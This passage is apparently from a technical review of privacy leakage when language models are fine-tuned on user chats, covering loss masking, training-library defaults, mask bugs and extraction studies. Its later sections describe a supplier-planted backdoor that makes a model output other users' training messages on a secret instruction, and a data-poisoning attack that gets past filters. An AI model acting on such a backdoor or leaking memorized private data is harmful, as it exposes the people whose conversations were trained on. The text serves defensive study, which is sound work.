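Zhang and Mireshghallah (August 2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested whether harmless later training can make memorized personal data easier to extract. They used three open-weight models, with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters, that had memorized some Enron employees' email addresses but seldom output them. They trained each model by reinforcement learning on 1,052 short factual questions about obscure subjects. The reward was 1 for an answer containing the correct fact, 0.1 for any other answer, and 0 for a blank response. None of the training data contained an email address.

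Before and after this training, the researchers asked each model for the email addresses of 200 Enron employees. They had already removed addresses that followed several obvious patterns, such as firstname.lastname, because a model could guess those. In a separate test, they named no employees and asked the models to list any Enron addresses.

| Model | Share of the 200 addresses recovered, before → after | Real addresses listed without a name, before → after |
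|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% → 5.0% | 0 → 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% → 13.5% | 5 → 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% → 37.0% | 50 → 83 |

To control for lucky guesses, the researchers invented 100 employees with addresses that don't appear in the Enron emails. The models never produced any of these decoys. In the listing test, the share of DeepSeek's addresses that were real stayed at about 82%, so the model was not simply inventing more of them. Scores on a short general-knowledge test stayed roughly level, and refusals fell only modestly or not at all, so a company that checked only those two things before release would have missed the change.

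The decoys don't rule out every kind of guessing. Their addresses combined part of a name with a two-digit number, which couldn't be guessed from any email convention. A model that got better at guessing Enron's less obvious formats would recover more real addresses but still fail on the decoys.

Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal data, but their example asks for a named person's birthday. So the training at least sometimes rewarded the models for recalling a fact about a named person, which is close to recalling that person's email address. Training on, say, chemistry questions might have had a smaller effect. The reported figures also come from the point in training when each model recovered the most addresses, so they show the worst case.

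The evidence covers one type of data from one company's English emails. The emails had been public for years, and the models learned the addresses in the first stage of training. It is unknown whether the same thing happens to a chat that was used once during SFT. But the experiment is consistent with the fine-tuning attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which further training also made the models output text they had learned earlier.

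A company that trains on users' conversations needs to test the final model for leakage. If it finds no leakage and then runs reinforcement learning to improve factual accuracy, the earlier test no longer describes the model that customers will use. If customers can fine-tune the model, the company also needs to test what they can extract afterward.

### Has anyone extracted private chats from a commercial product?

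None of the extraction studies above recovered a private user chat from a deployed commercial chatbot. The passages that researchers confirmed from ChatGPT and Gemini came from public web text, which was almost inevitable because the researchers counted an output as memorized only if it matched public text. If ChatGPT had reproduced a user's private message, the check would have recorded no match. Only the company that stores the chats can compare them with its model's outputs.

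Google has allowed a similar test on Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence and had learned from the personal emails of millions of users. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues placed canaries in its training data. Very rare canaries left no measurable trace. Even one that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, too low for the team to extract it. This is reassuring about Smart Compose, but the result dates from 2018 and concerns a much smaller type of model than today's chatbots.

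The closest real case is Iruda, a South Korean chatbot from the company Scatter Lab. Kim (2021) reported in The Korea Times that Iruda had given out names, addresses and bank account numbers of people who had submitted private conversations from the messaging service KakaoTalk to another of the company's apps for dating advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, the country's data protection authority found that Scatter Lab had trained Iruda on about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from 600,000 users without removing names, phone numbers or addresses.

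However, Iruda is weak evidence about memorization, because the chatbot chose its replies from a database of 100 million real messages. It could repeat someone's address without having stored it in the model's parameters. Scatter Lab also revealed 22 first names and 34 locations by posting 1,431 KakaoTalk messages with its models on the code-sharing site GitHub. The authority fined the company 103.3 million won, about $92,900, for eight violations of privacy law. Users also sued over the use of their conversations, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists a Seoul court's judgment of June 12, 2025 as under appeal.

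## Choosing which turns carry the loss

Before training on chats, a developer sets how much user turns count toward the loss. Setting this weight to zero probably does little harm to an ordinary assistant, because the evidence that counting user turns improves the model is mixed. The bigger practical danger is that the mask meant to exclude user turns doesn't work. Common software counts user turns by default for some data formats, and a faulty mask may not be visible in the training curve.

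### What masking removes

Full-sequence loss is the sum of two parts, L = L_user + L_reply. To lower it, the training software uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and every counted token adds a term to that gradient. If zₖ is the raw score the model gave to candidate token k, and pₖ the resulting probability, the slope for that score is:

∂loss/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1 if k is the token that came next, and pₖ if it is not

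If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is −0.9, so the update raises that score and lowers the other tokens' scores. Loss masking multiplies these slopes by zero at every user token, so the model is not directly trained to predict the user's next word.

The reply's loss still depends on the user's words. To predict a reply, the model turns each token of the user's message into an internal representation, a list of numbers that it uses again at later positions. If hₛ is the representation of the user token at position s, and θ stands for the parameters, then:

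∂L_reply/∂θ = (part from processing the reply itself) + Σₛ (∂L_reply/∂hₛ) · (∂hₛ/∂θ)

The second part is usually nonzero. It changes how the model processes the user's message in ways that make the reply easier to predict.

### A policy number that the reply never uses

Priya, an invented user, writes, "My policy number is 4827. Does it cover a burst pipe?" The model answers that most home policies cover sudden leaks and suggests checking the exclusions. If each digit is one token and the model at first gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1, each digit has a loss of 2.3 and the whole number has a loss of 9.2.

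Full-sequence loss includes that 9.2, and the model can reduce it only by assigning these digits a higher probability after these words. If repeated training raises each digit's probability to 0.9, the loss on the number falls to 0.4. Anyone who could make the model continue the same opening would then get 4827 about two times in three. In a real data set, other customers' numbers would follow the same phrase, so the model would need something distinctive earlier in the chat to single out Priya's.

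Response-only loss leaves out the 9.2 nats of loss on the digits of the policy number, 4827. If the same reply would suit policy 9135 equally well, the digits don't help predict it, and training generally doesn't push the model to store them. Suppose instead that the insurer's commercial policies all start with 4, and the reply begins "Your commercial policy". The first digit now helps predict the reply, so training pushes the model to use the 4, but the 827 still doesn't help.

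Training many times on a small data set complicates this. The number appears in only one chat, so the model could learn it as a cue for that chat's reply. That link leads from the number to the reply, and an attacker who wants the number needs the reverse. But the same parameters process every token, so masking the number doesn't guarantee that its probability stays the same. In the extraction experiments by Barbero and colleagues described earlier, some training questions became far more probable during reinforcement learning, even though the model wasn't rewarded for predicting them.

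Chatterjee and colleagues measured the overall effect of training on text with a loss weight of zero. After response-only training, the models gave their training prompts a lower average probability than the base models had. With a positive prompt weight, the probability rose. This fits the gradient argument, but an average over whole prompts could hide a rise for a few rare strings. The comparison also lacks prompts from outside the training set, so it can't separate memorization from a general change in how the model predicts questions.

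### Does counting user turns make a better assistant?

The usual reason for including user turns in the loss is that they contain information about how people phrase tasks, which response-only loss uses only indirectly. Chatterjee and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, with five base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The three data sets held about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, 52,000 machine-written ones, and 150,000 from a mixed collection. They used five benchmarks to measure knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and conversation.

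Across the 15 combinations of model and data set, response-only loss with full weight on replies never had the best average score, and full-sequence loss had it once. Low-to-moderate prompt weights generally did best, and the average best weight ranged from 0.17 on the reasoning benchmark to 0.48 on the instruction-following one. The best weights beat response-only loss by a relative average of 6.55%, and some of the advantage remained after further training on people's preferences.

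That average probably overstates what a developer would gain, because it compares a single fixed weighting with the best of 35, picked on the same benchmarks that supply the scores. Nine of the 15 gains were below 5%. In 32 of the 75 combinations of model, data set and benchmark, the best prompt weight was zero. Lowering the reply weight in those cases only multiplies the whole loss by a constant, yet for Mistral 7B on the largest data set this alone came with a gain of 1.6%. Gains of that size elsewhere are therefore poor evidence for counting prompts. The largest gain is harder to dismiss. Mistral 7B's average score on the machine-written data rose from 53.2 to 64.0 with weights of 0.6 on prompts and 0.4 on replies.

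There is also no reliable rule for when a prompt weight helps. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, earlier work found that full-sequence loss helped mainly when prompts were long and answers short, or when examples were few. In their own results, by contrast, lower prompt weights suited data sets with longer prompts, but that pattern rests on only three data sets, none of which was a company's chat log.

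Including prompts in the loss might help more with languages that are scarce in the original training text. Ogundepo, Oladipo and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 30,000 synthetic maths problems in nine languages in *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages*. The model's average accuracy on a separate test was 39.4% when the loss covered both problems and solutions, and 38.7% when it covered only the solutions. The researchers suggest that the extra signal helps the model understand the languages.

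| Test language | Problems and solutions counted | Only solutions counted |
|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 25.6% | 19.6% |
| Swahili | 54.4% | 50.8% |
| Zulu | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Igbo | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Hausa | 32.4% | 32.8% |
| English | 65.6% | 69.2% |
| French | 51.6% | 53.2% |

With 250 questions per language, the difference in the overall average is 12 correct answers out of 1,750. Yoruba alone accounts for a difference of 15, and four of the seven languages did slightly better with the problems masked. These results are a reason to run the comparison in a language such as Yoruba, but only a weak reason to count user turns in the loss everywhere. A developer could also use synthetic or public questions, as Ogundepo and colleagues did, and get any benefit without training on private messages.

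### Models trained to write as users

Developers of user simulators can't mask user turns, because the model has to learn to write them. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* describes fine-tuning on logs of real users as the typical approach. Naous and colleagues found that ordinary assistants prompted to play a user, the obvious alternative, don't resemble real users. A detector of AI-written text gave the prompted assistants' messages an average score of 0% to 3% for being human, compared with 80% for the researchers' larger simulator and 90% for real users.

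A realistic user simulator can expose weaknesses that a merely polite one misses. GPT-4o scored 74.6 on maths and programming tasks when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 when the trained simulator did. Some of that drop may come from the simulator's mistakes. It added requirements that weren't in the original task in 44% of conversations, and its successor's developers found that it sometimes ends a chat before stating everything it was supposed to ask for.

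Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) describe that successor, UserLM-2.0, in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They prepared 199,249 WildChat conversations with at least two user turns, used most of them to fine-tune a model on the user's side, and then applied reinforcement learning. Part of the reward came from a second model, retrained every 25 steps to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. UserLM-2.0 produced a usable conversation, meaning one that covered the task and seemed natural, for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

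The second stage could also affect privacy, because Gul and colleagues' quality checks penalize a simulator for copying the task description or its own earlier turns, but not for copying a real person's message from the training data. Such a copy might well pass as natural. They did not report a test for memorized messages, so how often simulators copy them is unknown.

Some simulators also learn from more than the messages. *Intent Speaks Louder* (2026) trains one on 444,635 user turns from LMSYS-Chat-1M and on profiles that summarize each user's lasting attributes and preferences. In one of Naous and colleagues' variants, the model learned to write a user's first message when given only the marker that opens a user turn. Barbero and colleagues used much the same prompt to extract training data from ordinary chat models.

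A company can limit the risk by not releasing the simulator and by keeping it separate from the assistant that customers use. But Naous and colleagues suggest using a simulator's conversations to train the assistant. A real user's message could then reach the assistant through a synthetic chat, so the company would need to check the simulator's output for copied text first.

### Reasons to mask, and stricter options

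An assistant has to understand users' messages but not write them, so including user turns in the loss trains a skill the product doesn't need and rewards the model for memorizing them. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) identify loss on users' queries as the basis of an attack that recovers those queries. The next section covers their results.

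Another reason to leave prompts out of the loss is that a model trained on them may start to imitate them instead of acting on them, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to training. For models that use tools, Verma says the loss should count the model's own reasoning, tool calls and answers, but not the search results or web pages that come back, because otherwise the model learns to invent tool results. In customers' sessions, tool results also include emails and files that a tool has opened, so a company that masked only the users' typed messages would still train the model to predict the text of those emails and files.

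A small positive weight is more of a compromise in performance than in privacy. At a weight of 0.2, each pass over Priya's message pushes the model towards 4827 about a fifth as hard as at full weight, so five passes push it about as hard as one full-weight pass. Chatterjee and colleagues used five passes on their smallest data set.

Developers can also apply the loss to fewer turns than ordinary response-only training does. *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a study of dialogue models, computes the loss only on the final turn of each conversation and keeps everything before it as context. If a chat log ends with a reply, this would also exclude from the loss any personal details that earlier replies repeated.

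The strictest option is to remove the user's message from the input altogether. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1,030 replies with no questions attached. An automated judge preferred these models' answers to those of normally trained versions about 43% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untrained base models won less than 5% of the time against the same versions. The model never processes the user's message during this training, so it can learn only details that appear in the reply. Removing the message lowers quality somewhat, at least on general questions and with these models, which are now old. This option may suit a developer who wants a model to learn a style of answering from very sensitive chats.

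### What the software counts by default

A developer who doesn't choose which turns carry the loss gets the software's default. In TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, the default depends on how the developer has stored the data. The table follows *SFT Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for version 1.12.0.

| Form of the data | What the loss counts by default | How to change it |
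|---|---|---|
| Plain text | All of it | Convert the data to one of the next two forms |
| A conversation as a list of messages | User turns and replies | Set `assistant_only_loss=True` |
| A prompt and a completion, stored separately | The completion only | Set `completion_only_loss=False` to add the prompt |
| Any data passed through a custom formatting function | All of it, because TRL then treats it as plain text | Don't use the function, and store prompt and completion separately |
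| Text already converted to tokens, with no mask | All of it | Supply a mask or labels |

Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that several training tools, including TRL 0.15.1, computed the loss on users' queries by default. In version 0.20.0, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL computes the loss only on completions by default when the data separates them from prompts. But chat logs are naturally lists of messages, and for those TRL still includes the user's messages in the loss unless the developer changes the setting.

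The setting also has to match the data. `completion_only_loss=True` works only for separate prompts and completions, so a company that sets it on a list of messages may wrongly assume that user turns are excluded from the loss. If a completion contains several turns, the developer needs both settings, because completion-only loss would count any user turn inside it.

Later training stages can have different defaults. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with learning from preferred and rejected answers, includes an ordinary prediction loss. According to *Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)*, the documentation for Tunix, another training library, the Tunix and TRL versions of ORPO both apply that loss to prompts as well as completions by default. A company could therefore mask user turns during SFT and then train on the same people's words in the next stage.

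The word "masking" can mislead because it has the opposite meaning for diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden words anywhere in a text. Masking a token there means hiding it so that the model has to predict it, whereas loss masking excludes the token from what the model is trained to predict. Developers usually hide only words in the reply, so the model gets no training in reconstructing the prompt (*Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) instead hides words in both the prompt and the reply, over 12 passes through the fine-tuning data. It would be accurate to report that its developers "masked the prompts", but this would mean that the model was trained to predict words in them.

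### How masks fail, and how to catch it

TRL gives the label −100 to each token that the loss should ignore. To check a mask, a developer takes a prepared training example, keeps only the tokens with other labels, and turns them back into text. For Priya's chat, the result should be only the reply about burst pipes, perhaps followed by an end marker. *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, recommends this check because a training run can finish normally even when the loss counts the wrong tokens. Verma likewise notes that the loss can fall smoothly whether the mask is right or wrong.

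**A wrong or missing marker.** TRL's assistant-only setting finds the replies using special keywords in the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into one string. Verma found that the template for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, lacked them. Depending on the version, TRL either stopped with an error or masked every token, in which case the check would return an empty string. Hugging Face now says that TRL corrects the templates of known model families automatically, but developers still have to check others. An empty result is the safer failure for privacy, since the model learns nothing from the chat. Custom code can instead expose the user's words if it starts by counting every token toward the loss and then searches for user turns to mask. If it looks for the wrong marker, it finds no user turns, and Priya's whole message appears in the check.

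**Later turns in a long chat.** An older edition of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes finding replies by searching for a phrase such as "### Answer:". For chats with several turns, the developer also had to supply the phrase that opens a user turn. Code that finds only the start of the first reply may include everything after it in the loss. The check would then show Priya's first message masked but her second one exposed, so testing only single-turn chats would miss the error. The search can also fail when a user pastes an old transcript that contains "### Answer:". The check then shows part of the user's message, starting just after the pasted phrase.

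**Packed and shortened examples.** To save computing time, developers often pack several chats into one long sequence. One of TRL's packing modes cuts chats in the middle, so a sequence can begin halfway through a user's message, with no marker before it. Code that looks for markers after packing may not recognize that text as the user's. In the check, the missed text appears as a fragment of a user turn at the start of a sequence, often from a different person than the text after it. Developers can avoid this by building the mask before packing and cutting it at the same points as the text.

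Truncating long examples causes a different error. TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of an example by default, so if Priya pastes a 1,500-token policy document before her question, the reply is cut off. With response-only loss, the check finds no tokens to train on, and the model learns nothing from the example. With full-sequence loss, the model trains only on her document.

Verma recommends building the mask piece by piece as the software assembles the conversation, while the author of each part is still identified. Before training, the developer should confirm that the mask is the same length as the text, that it includes at least one token in the loss, and that it is zero for all user turns. Verma also suggests that a person read one example. One is too few for private chats, because several of these errors affect only long, packed or unusual conversations. If the software records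 who wrote each token, it can count the user tokens left in the loss across the whole data set, which should be zero.

Even when the loss includes no user turns, it can include private details that the model's replies repeat. If the model answered Priya with "Policy 4827 covers burst pipes", her policy number would be part of a correctly labelled reply, so a count of user text in the loss would miss it. Comparing the text included in the loss with the user's own turns, and flagging any number, name or long phrase that appears in both, would catch it. Changing the mask for user turns would not remove the number, because it is in the reply the model is trained to write.

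## Measured leakage with and without loss on user turns

Masking user turns makes their text much harder to extract, but some of it can still leak. The most direct evidence comes from researchers who fine-tuned the same model with full-sequence loss and with response-only loss, then attacked both versions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that masking makes extraction infeasible. Furukawa and Oprea still recovered some masked questions. Judging from their figures, masking removed roughly 50% to 70% of the leakage caused by fine-tuning with full-sequence loss.

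### A backdoor planted by the model's supplier

Many companies build a chatbot by fine-tuning an open-weight model from another developer. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a dishonest developer could use such a model to steal the company's training data. Before releasing the model, the developer plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that makes the model repeat user messages from its training when it receives a secret instruction. A company then fine-tunes the model on its own data and puts it online. When the developer sends the secret instruction through the ordinary chat window, the model writes out messages from the company's data, which the developer has never seen.

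The attack depends on full-sequence loss, which trains the model to predict what users write after the marker that opens their turn. Users of a chat product normally can't see those predictions, but the backdoor makes them available in replies. For messages beginning with "Please", Zhang and colleagues compared the next words that the model predicted in a user turn with those it predicted when answering the secret instruction. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

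The researchers tested four models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each for five passes over 5,000 examples, which were either general instructions from the Dolly collection or a mix of general and finance questions. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of the messages word for word, even when the attacker had to guess how they began. When the attacker knew every opening word and how many messages started with it, the attack recovered up to 94.9% from the largest model.

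To test masking, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one backdoored model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the Dolly examples with response-only loss. They measured leakage with a match ratio:

match ratio = 2 × (tokens shared before the first difference) / (tokens in the output + tokens in the real message)

If an output and a real message are each 20 tokens long and their first five tokens agree, the ratio is 10/40, or 25%. The researchers generated ten outputs for each opening word and reported both the average ratio and the best of the ten.

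| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average match | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, full-sequence loss | 29.8% | 63.5% |
| No backdoor, full-sequence loss | 13.4% | 27.4% |
| Backdoor, response-only loss | 5.2% | 14.3% |

Masking the messages lowered the match more than leaving out the backdoor did. Zhang and colleagues therefore call extraction infeasible when the loss excludes queries. The remaining 5.2% match may be mostly coincidence, since the attacker supplies the opening word and an unrelated sentence can share the next one. In one example from the paper, a wrong output scored 6% only because it began with "At the", like the real message.

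The test has no comparison with a model that never saw the messages, so it can't show how much of the 5.2% is coincidence. It also covers only one model and one data set. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many whole messages the masked model reproduced word for word, which would have been more informative than the match ratio. Without masking, the same model reproduced 39.6% of the messages word for word across 15,000 outputs.

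Other changes to training gave little or no protection. The average match was 30.6% when the company fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA and 30.2% when it stored the finished model at lower numerical precision. More passes over the data generally increased leakage. Zhang and colleagues also tried differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the trained model. On a set of math problems, it cut the average match for Llama 3.1 8B from 50.9% to about 1%, but the model's accuracy fell from 14.0% to between 1.2% and 4.6%. Because the masking test used a different model and different data, these figures don't show whether masking or differential privacy protects better.

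The 76.3% is also far from typical. When Furukawa and Oprea repeated the backdoor attack on the finance data, it recovered between 1.0% and 5.7% of the questions, even though they also counted near-copies. For both Qwen models, the backdoored version leaked less than an ordinary fine-tuned one. The recovery rates may be lower because Furukawa and Oprea started from models already trained to chat, made three passes over the data rather than the original attack's five, and generated an average of 100 outputs per opening word rather than 2,000.

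### A user who poisons the training data

In Furukawa and Oprea's own attack, the attacker is one of many people whose chats a company collects, and wants to read the questions the others asked. The attacker poisons the training data by contributing examples designed to change how the trained model behaves, and needs no control over the original model.

Ordinary training examples have a question in the user turn and an answer in the reply. The attacker contributes some of these, and others where the user asks for a question on some subject and the reply is a question. Training on the second kind teaches the model to write questions on request, and its questions sometimes closely copy those from other people's chats. The attacker needs only the finished model's replies, not token probabilities.

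The researchers fine-tuned four models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 5,000 examples from either OpenMathInstruct, a set of math problems, or AceReason, which covers math and coding. They counted a question as recovered "near-verbatim" if any output had a character-level similarity to it of at least 80% for OpenMathInstruct or 75% for AceReason. With full-sequence loss, 100 poisoned examples raised the recovery rate for every combination of model and data set. The smallest increase was from 1.19% to 1.28%, and the largest was more than fourfold, from 1.21% to 5.53%.

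These rates depend on how many outputs the attacker generates. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on OpenMathInstruct, raising the average number of outputs per subject from 100 to 1,000 increased recovery from 6.48% to 19.31%. Collecting more data didn't dilute the poison, at least at this scale, since the same 100 poisoned examples were about as effective among 10,000 training examples as among 2,500.

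In the main experiments, the attacker wrote both sides of the contributed chats, as someone who submits finished transcripts could. An attacker has less control when a company trains on chats from its own product, because the company's model writes the replies. Furukawa and Oprea also simulated this case and found that the attack still worked, but less well. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked 3.49% of the OpenMathInstruct questions, compared with 8.44% when the attacker wrote both sides and 2.38% without poisoning.

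A company would struggle to notice the poisoning. The best filter that Furukawa and Oprea tried caught 39% of the poisoned examples, and 63% of the examples it flagged were not poisoned. A language model asked to screen out unsuitable examples caught 4%. Poisoning also had little effect on the quality of the models' answers, so routine quality tests probably wouldn't reveal it.

### How much leakage masking removed

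Furukawa and Oprea tested response-only loss on two of the models with both data sets. The table shows the share of training questions they recovered near-verbatim. "Before" is the rate for the model before it was trained on the questions.

| Model and data | Before | Full-sequence loss | Response-only loss | Full-sequence loss, poisoned | Response-only loss, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 1.19% | 6.48% | 1.70% |
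| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 0.93% | 2.77% | 1.07% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 0.61% | 1.28% | 0.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.61% | 6.07% | 0.77% |

A model that has never been fine-tuned on these questions can still match a few, because it may write a common textbook problem or one that appeared earlier in its training data. Masking during fine-tuning can't prevent those matches, so a fair estimate of its effect subtracts them. For Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathInstruct, fine-tuning with full-sequence loss added 1.84 − 0.51 = 1.33 percentage points, and response-only loss added 1.19 − 0.51 = 0.68. Masking therefore removed 49% of the leakage that fine-tuning added. Without the subtraction, the reduction would appear to be 35%.

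| Model and data | Added by full-sequence loss (points) | Added by response-only loss (points) | Removed by masking | Removed by masking when poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 1.33 | 0.68 | 49% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 1.95 | 0.57 | 71% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.85 | 0.27 | 68% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 1.90 | 0.61 | 68% | 87% |

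Masking also removed most of the extra leakage from poisoning. With response-only loss, poisoning raised near-verbatim recovery by at most 0.51 percentage points, or about 26 of roughly 5,000 questions, and in one case it lowered recovery by about 12 questions. Furukawa and Oprea don't report how much the rates vary between repeated training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The results are less reassuring when paraphrases are counted. Furukawa and Oprea also treated a question as recovered if an output had nearly the same meaning, according to a model that compares texts. By this measure, masking removed between 50% and 75% of the increase in recovery caused by unpoisoned fine-tuning. But poisoning increased recovery in all four settings even with masking. For Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathInstruct, the poisoned model trained with masking leaked slightly more (2.94%) than the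 unpoisoned model trained without it (2.73%).

Some of these matches may not come from memory. Fine-tuning on coding problems makes a model's outputs more like coding problems in style, and a new problem in that style can resemble a training question by chance. One of Furukawa and Oprea's examples of a match in meaning is a programming exercise on the same standard task as the original, but with different sample words. Subtracting the original model's rate doesn't correct for this, because that model hasn't learned the style. Comparing the outputs with similar questions that were left out of training would correct for it, but Furukawa and Oprea report no such comparison. The amount memorized may therefore be lower than the table suggests with either kind of loss, and the share that masking removes could be higher or lower.

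### Why the two studies disagree

Zhang and colleagues call extraction "infeasible" with masking, while Furukawa and Oprea conclude that masking reduces word-for-word leakage but doesn't eliminate the risk from poisoning. Their results are more similar than these conclusions suggest, because both found that masking greatly reduced leakage but didn't bring it to zero.

Part of the difference comes from the measures. The match ratio counts only the tokens before the first mismatch. Suppose a user wrote "Please find the area of a circle with radius 7" and the model produces "Please calculate the area of a circle with radius 7". If each word is one token, only "Please" counts, and the match ratio is 10%. The character comparison gives about 82%, enough for Furukawa and Oprea to count the question as recovered. They also generated more outputs and looked for any training question that at least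 one output matched. Zhang and colleagues averaged over opening words, which could hide a few well-memorized messages among many failures.

The attacks also depend on masking in different ways. Zhang and colleagues' backdoor reveals what the model has learned to predict in user turns, so it can reveal little if the loss excludes those turns. The poisoned examples put a question in the reply, which response-only loss still includes. Masking therefore weakens the model's memory of other people's questions but doesn't stop it from learning to write questions on request.

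The data probably matters too, because solutions to math problems often restate the problem. In one of Furukawa and Oprea's examples, the answer begins by repeating the whole equation and the range of values allowed. A model trained only on such answers still learns to write much of the question. Answers to Dolly's general instructions may contain less of the original instruction, though neither team measured this.

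Furukawa and Oprea's result is the safer guide for a company deciding whether to mask, because it includes the original model's rate and covers four settings instead of one. But both teams used instruction data sets, not private chats, and neither measured how often a name, address or phone number leaked. An output can be 80% similar to a message and still have the wrong phone number, or it can reveal someone's illness in a sentence that shares few words with the message.

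If the reply never uses a policy number, masking might protect that number better than it protects a math problem. It might protect a chronic illness less well if the replies keep referring to it. Neither study's data can show whether either is true.

### Names in hospital records

Szep and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets in which names and other personal details appeared in the input but not in the output the model had to produce. The tasks were classifying synthetic financial documents in seven languages, extracting facts from 2,553 German pathology reports, and writing follow-up plans from 26,306 hospital discharge letters.

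This is a direct test of masking only if the loss excluded the inputs, and Szep and colleagues don't say whether it did. Their wording suggests that it did. They describe the personal data as absent from the "training targets", and they removed names from the follow-up plans to "prevent direct training on sensitive information". But they say only that they trained with Hugging Face's SFTTrainer, and don't give the data format or the loss setting. As the previous section explained, SFTTrainer includes inputs in the loss for some formats and excludes them for others.

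The results don't settle whether the loss included the inputs either. Fine-tuning made the names in the discharge letters more probable. In Chatterjee and colleagues' experiment, response-only training made prompts less probable on average, so the rise is weak evidence that the loss included the inputs. But the models recovered few additional names, which is more consistent with masking. Learning the style of hospital letters could also have made names easier to predict under either kind of loss. The study therefore can't be cited as evidence that masking works or fails.

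The study does support the earlier warning about leakage counts reported without a comparison. When given the text just before each name in the financial documents, Llama 3.2 1B produced 3,601 correct names after fine-tuning and 3,402 before it. The documents were synthetic and reused stock names such as "John Doe".

Repeated training runs matter as much as the original model's score. An earlier section reported that this model's correct names on the hospital letters rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, when it was also given each name's first letter. The 91 came from one of five runs that differed only in their random starting point. The other four produced 29, 36, 36 and 36. The number of different names was 15 before fine-tuning and between 12 and 15 afterward, so the model was mostly repeating the same few names more often.

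The effect also varied with model size. When the first letter was supplied, the number of correct names rose in all four models with 3 billion parameters or fewer and fell in all three models with 4 billion to 12 billion. The larger models started from higher counts, probably because they are better at guessing names. Except for Llama 3.2 1B, these figures come from single runs, so the pattern is tentative.

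Szep and colleagues also tried more forceful prompts, such as one that presented the request as a data-recovery task. They counted any name from the hospital collection, even if it belonged somewhere else. The fine-tuned model produced 46,186 such names, many times more than with the plain text alone. Szep and colleagues conclude that the plain-text attack underestimates memorization. But the original model, which had not been trained on the letters, produced 45,637 names with the same prompt. Most of these matches are therefore weak evidence of what the model memorized from the letters, and many are probably common German names.

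### Four attempts to reduce the leakage

Szep and colleagues tested four protections on the same data. Differential privacy adds noise during training and limits the influence of each example. Unlearning lowers the probability of selected names after training, and regularization does much the same during training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the finished model on pairs of texts, one with the personal data hidden and one with it visible, to make the hidden version more likely relative to the other.

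The table gives averages for Llama 3.2 1B on the discharge letters, with the first letter of each name supplied. The task score measures how closely the model's follow-up plans resembled the real ones.

| Training | Runs | Correct names | Different names | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 25 | 15 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 | 45.6 | 14.0 | 0.719 |
| Differential privacy | 3 | 27.3 | 13.0 | 0.701 |
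| Unlearning | 5 | 29.0 | 13.8 | 0.700 |
| DPO | 5 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 0.721 |

Differential privacy appears to cut leakage by 40%, from an average of 45.6 names to 27.3, but much of that reduction depends on one ordinary fine-tuning run that produced 91 names. Without that run, ordinary fine-tuning averages about 34 names and the reduction is 20%. All three protections bring the count close to the original model's 25. A method that only undoes the effect of fine-tuning could not be expected to go much lower.

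Regularization is meant to suppress names, but it made the leakage far worse in the single run Szep and colleagues tested on this data. The model produced correct names 6,841 times, covering 142 different names. The researchers attribute the method's poor results to conflicting goals during training.

DPO looked best on a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. It reduced the number of correct names from 48 to 3, while differential privacy and unlearning left it at 50 and 51. The task score fell from 0.739 to 0.701. This was also a single run, but 3 is well below the original model's 83, so DPO seems to have made the model avoid names in general. That would help against an attacker using similar prompts, but the names may still be in the parameters. Nasr and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks, described earlier, recovered text that chat training had only hidden.

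### Tests with invented personal data in chats

Two further studies placed invented personal data in chats, which is closer to a company training on its users' conversations. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) built multi-turn medical and legal conversations and added invented email addresses, cities and dates of birth. They defined the training loss over the replies only. The attacker knows a person's name, and sometimes their symptoms or legal problem, and tries to recover one of the missing details.

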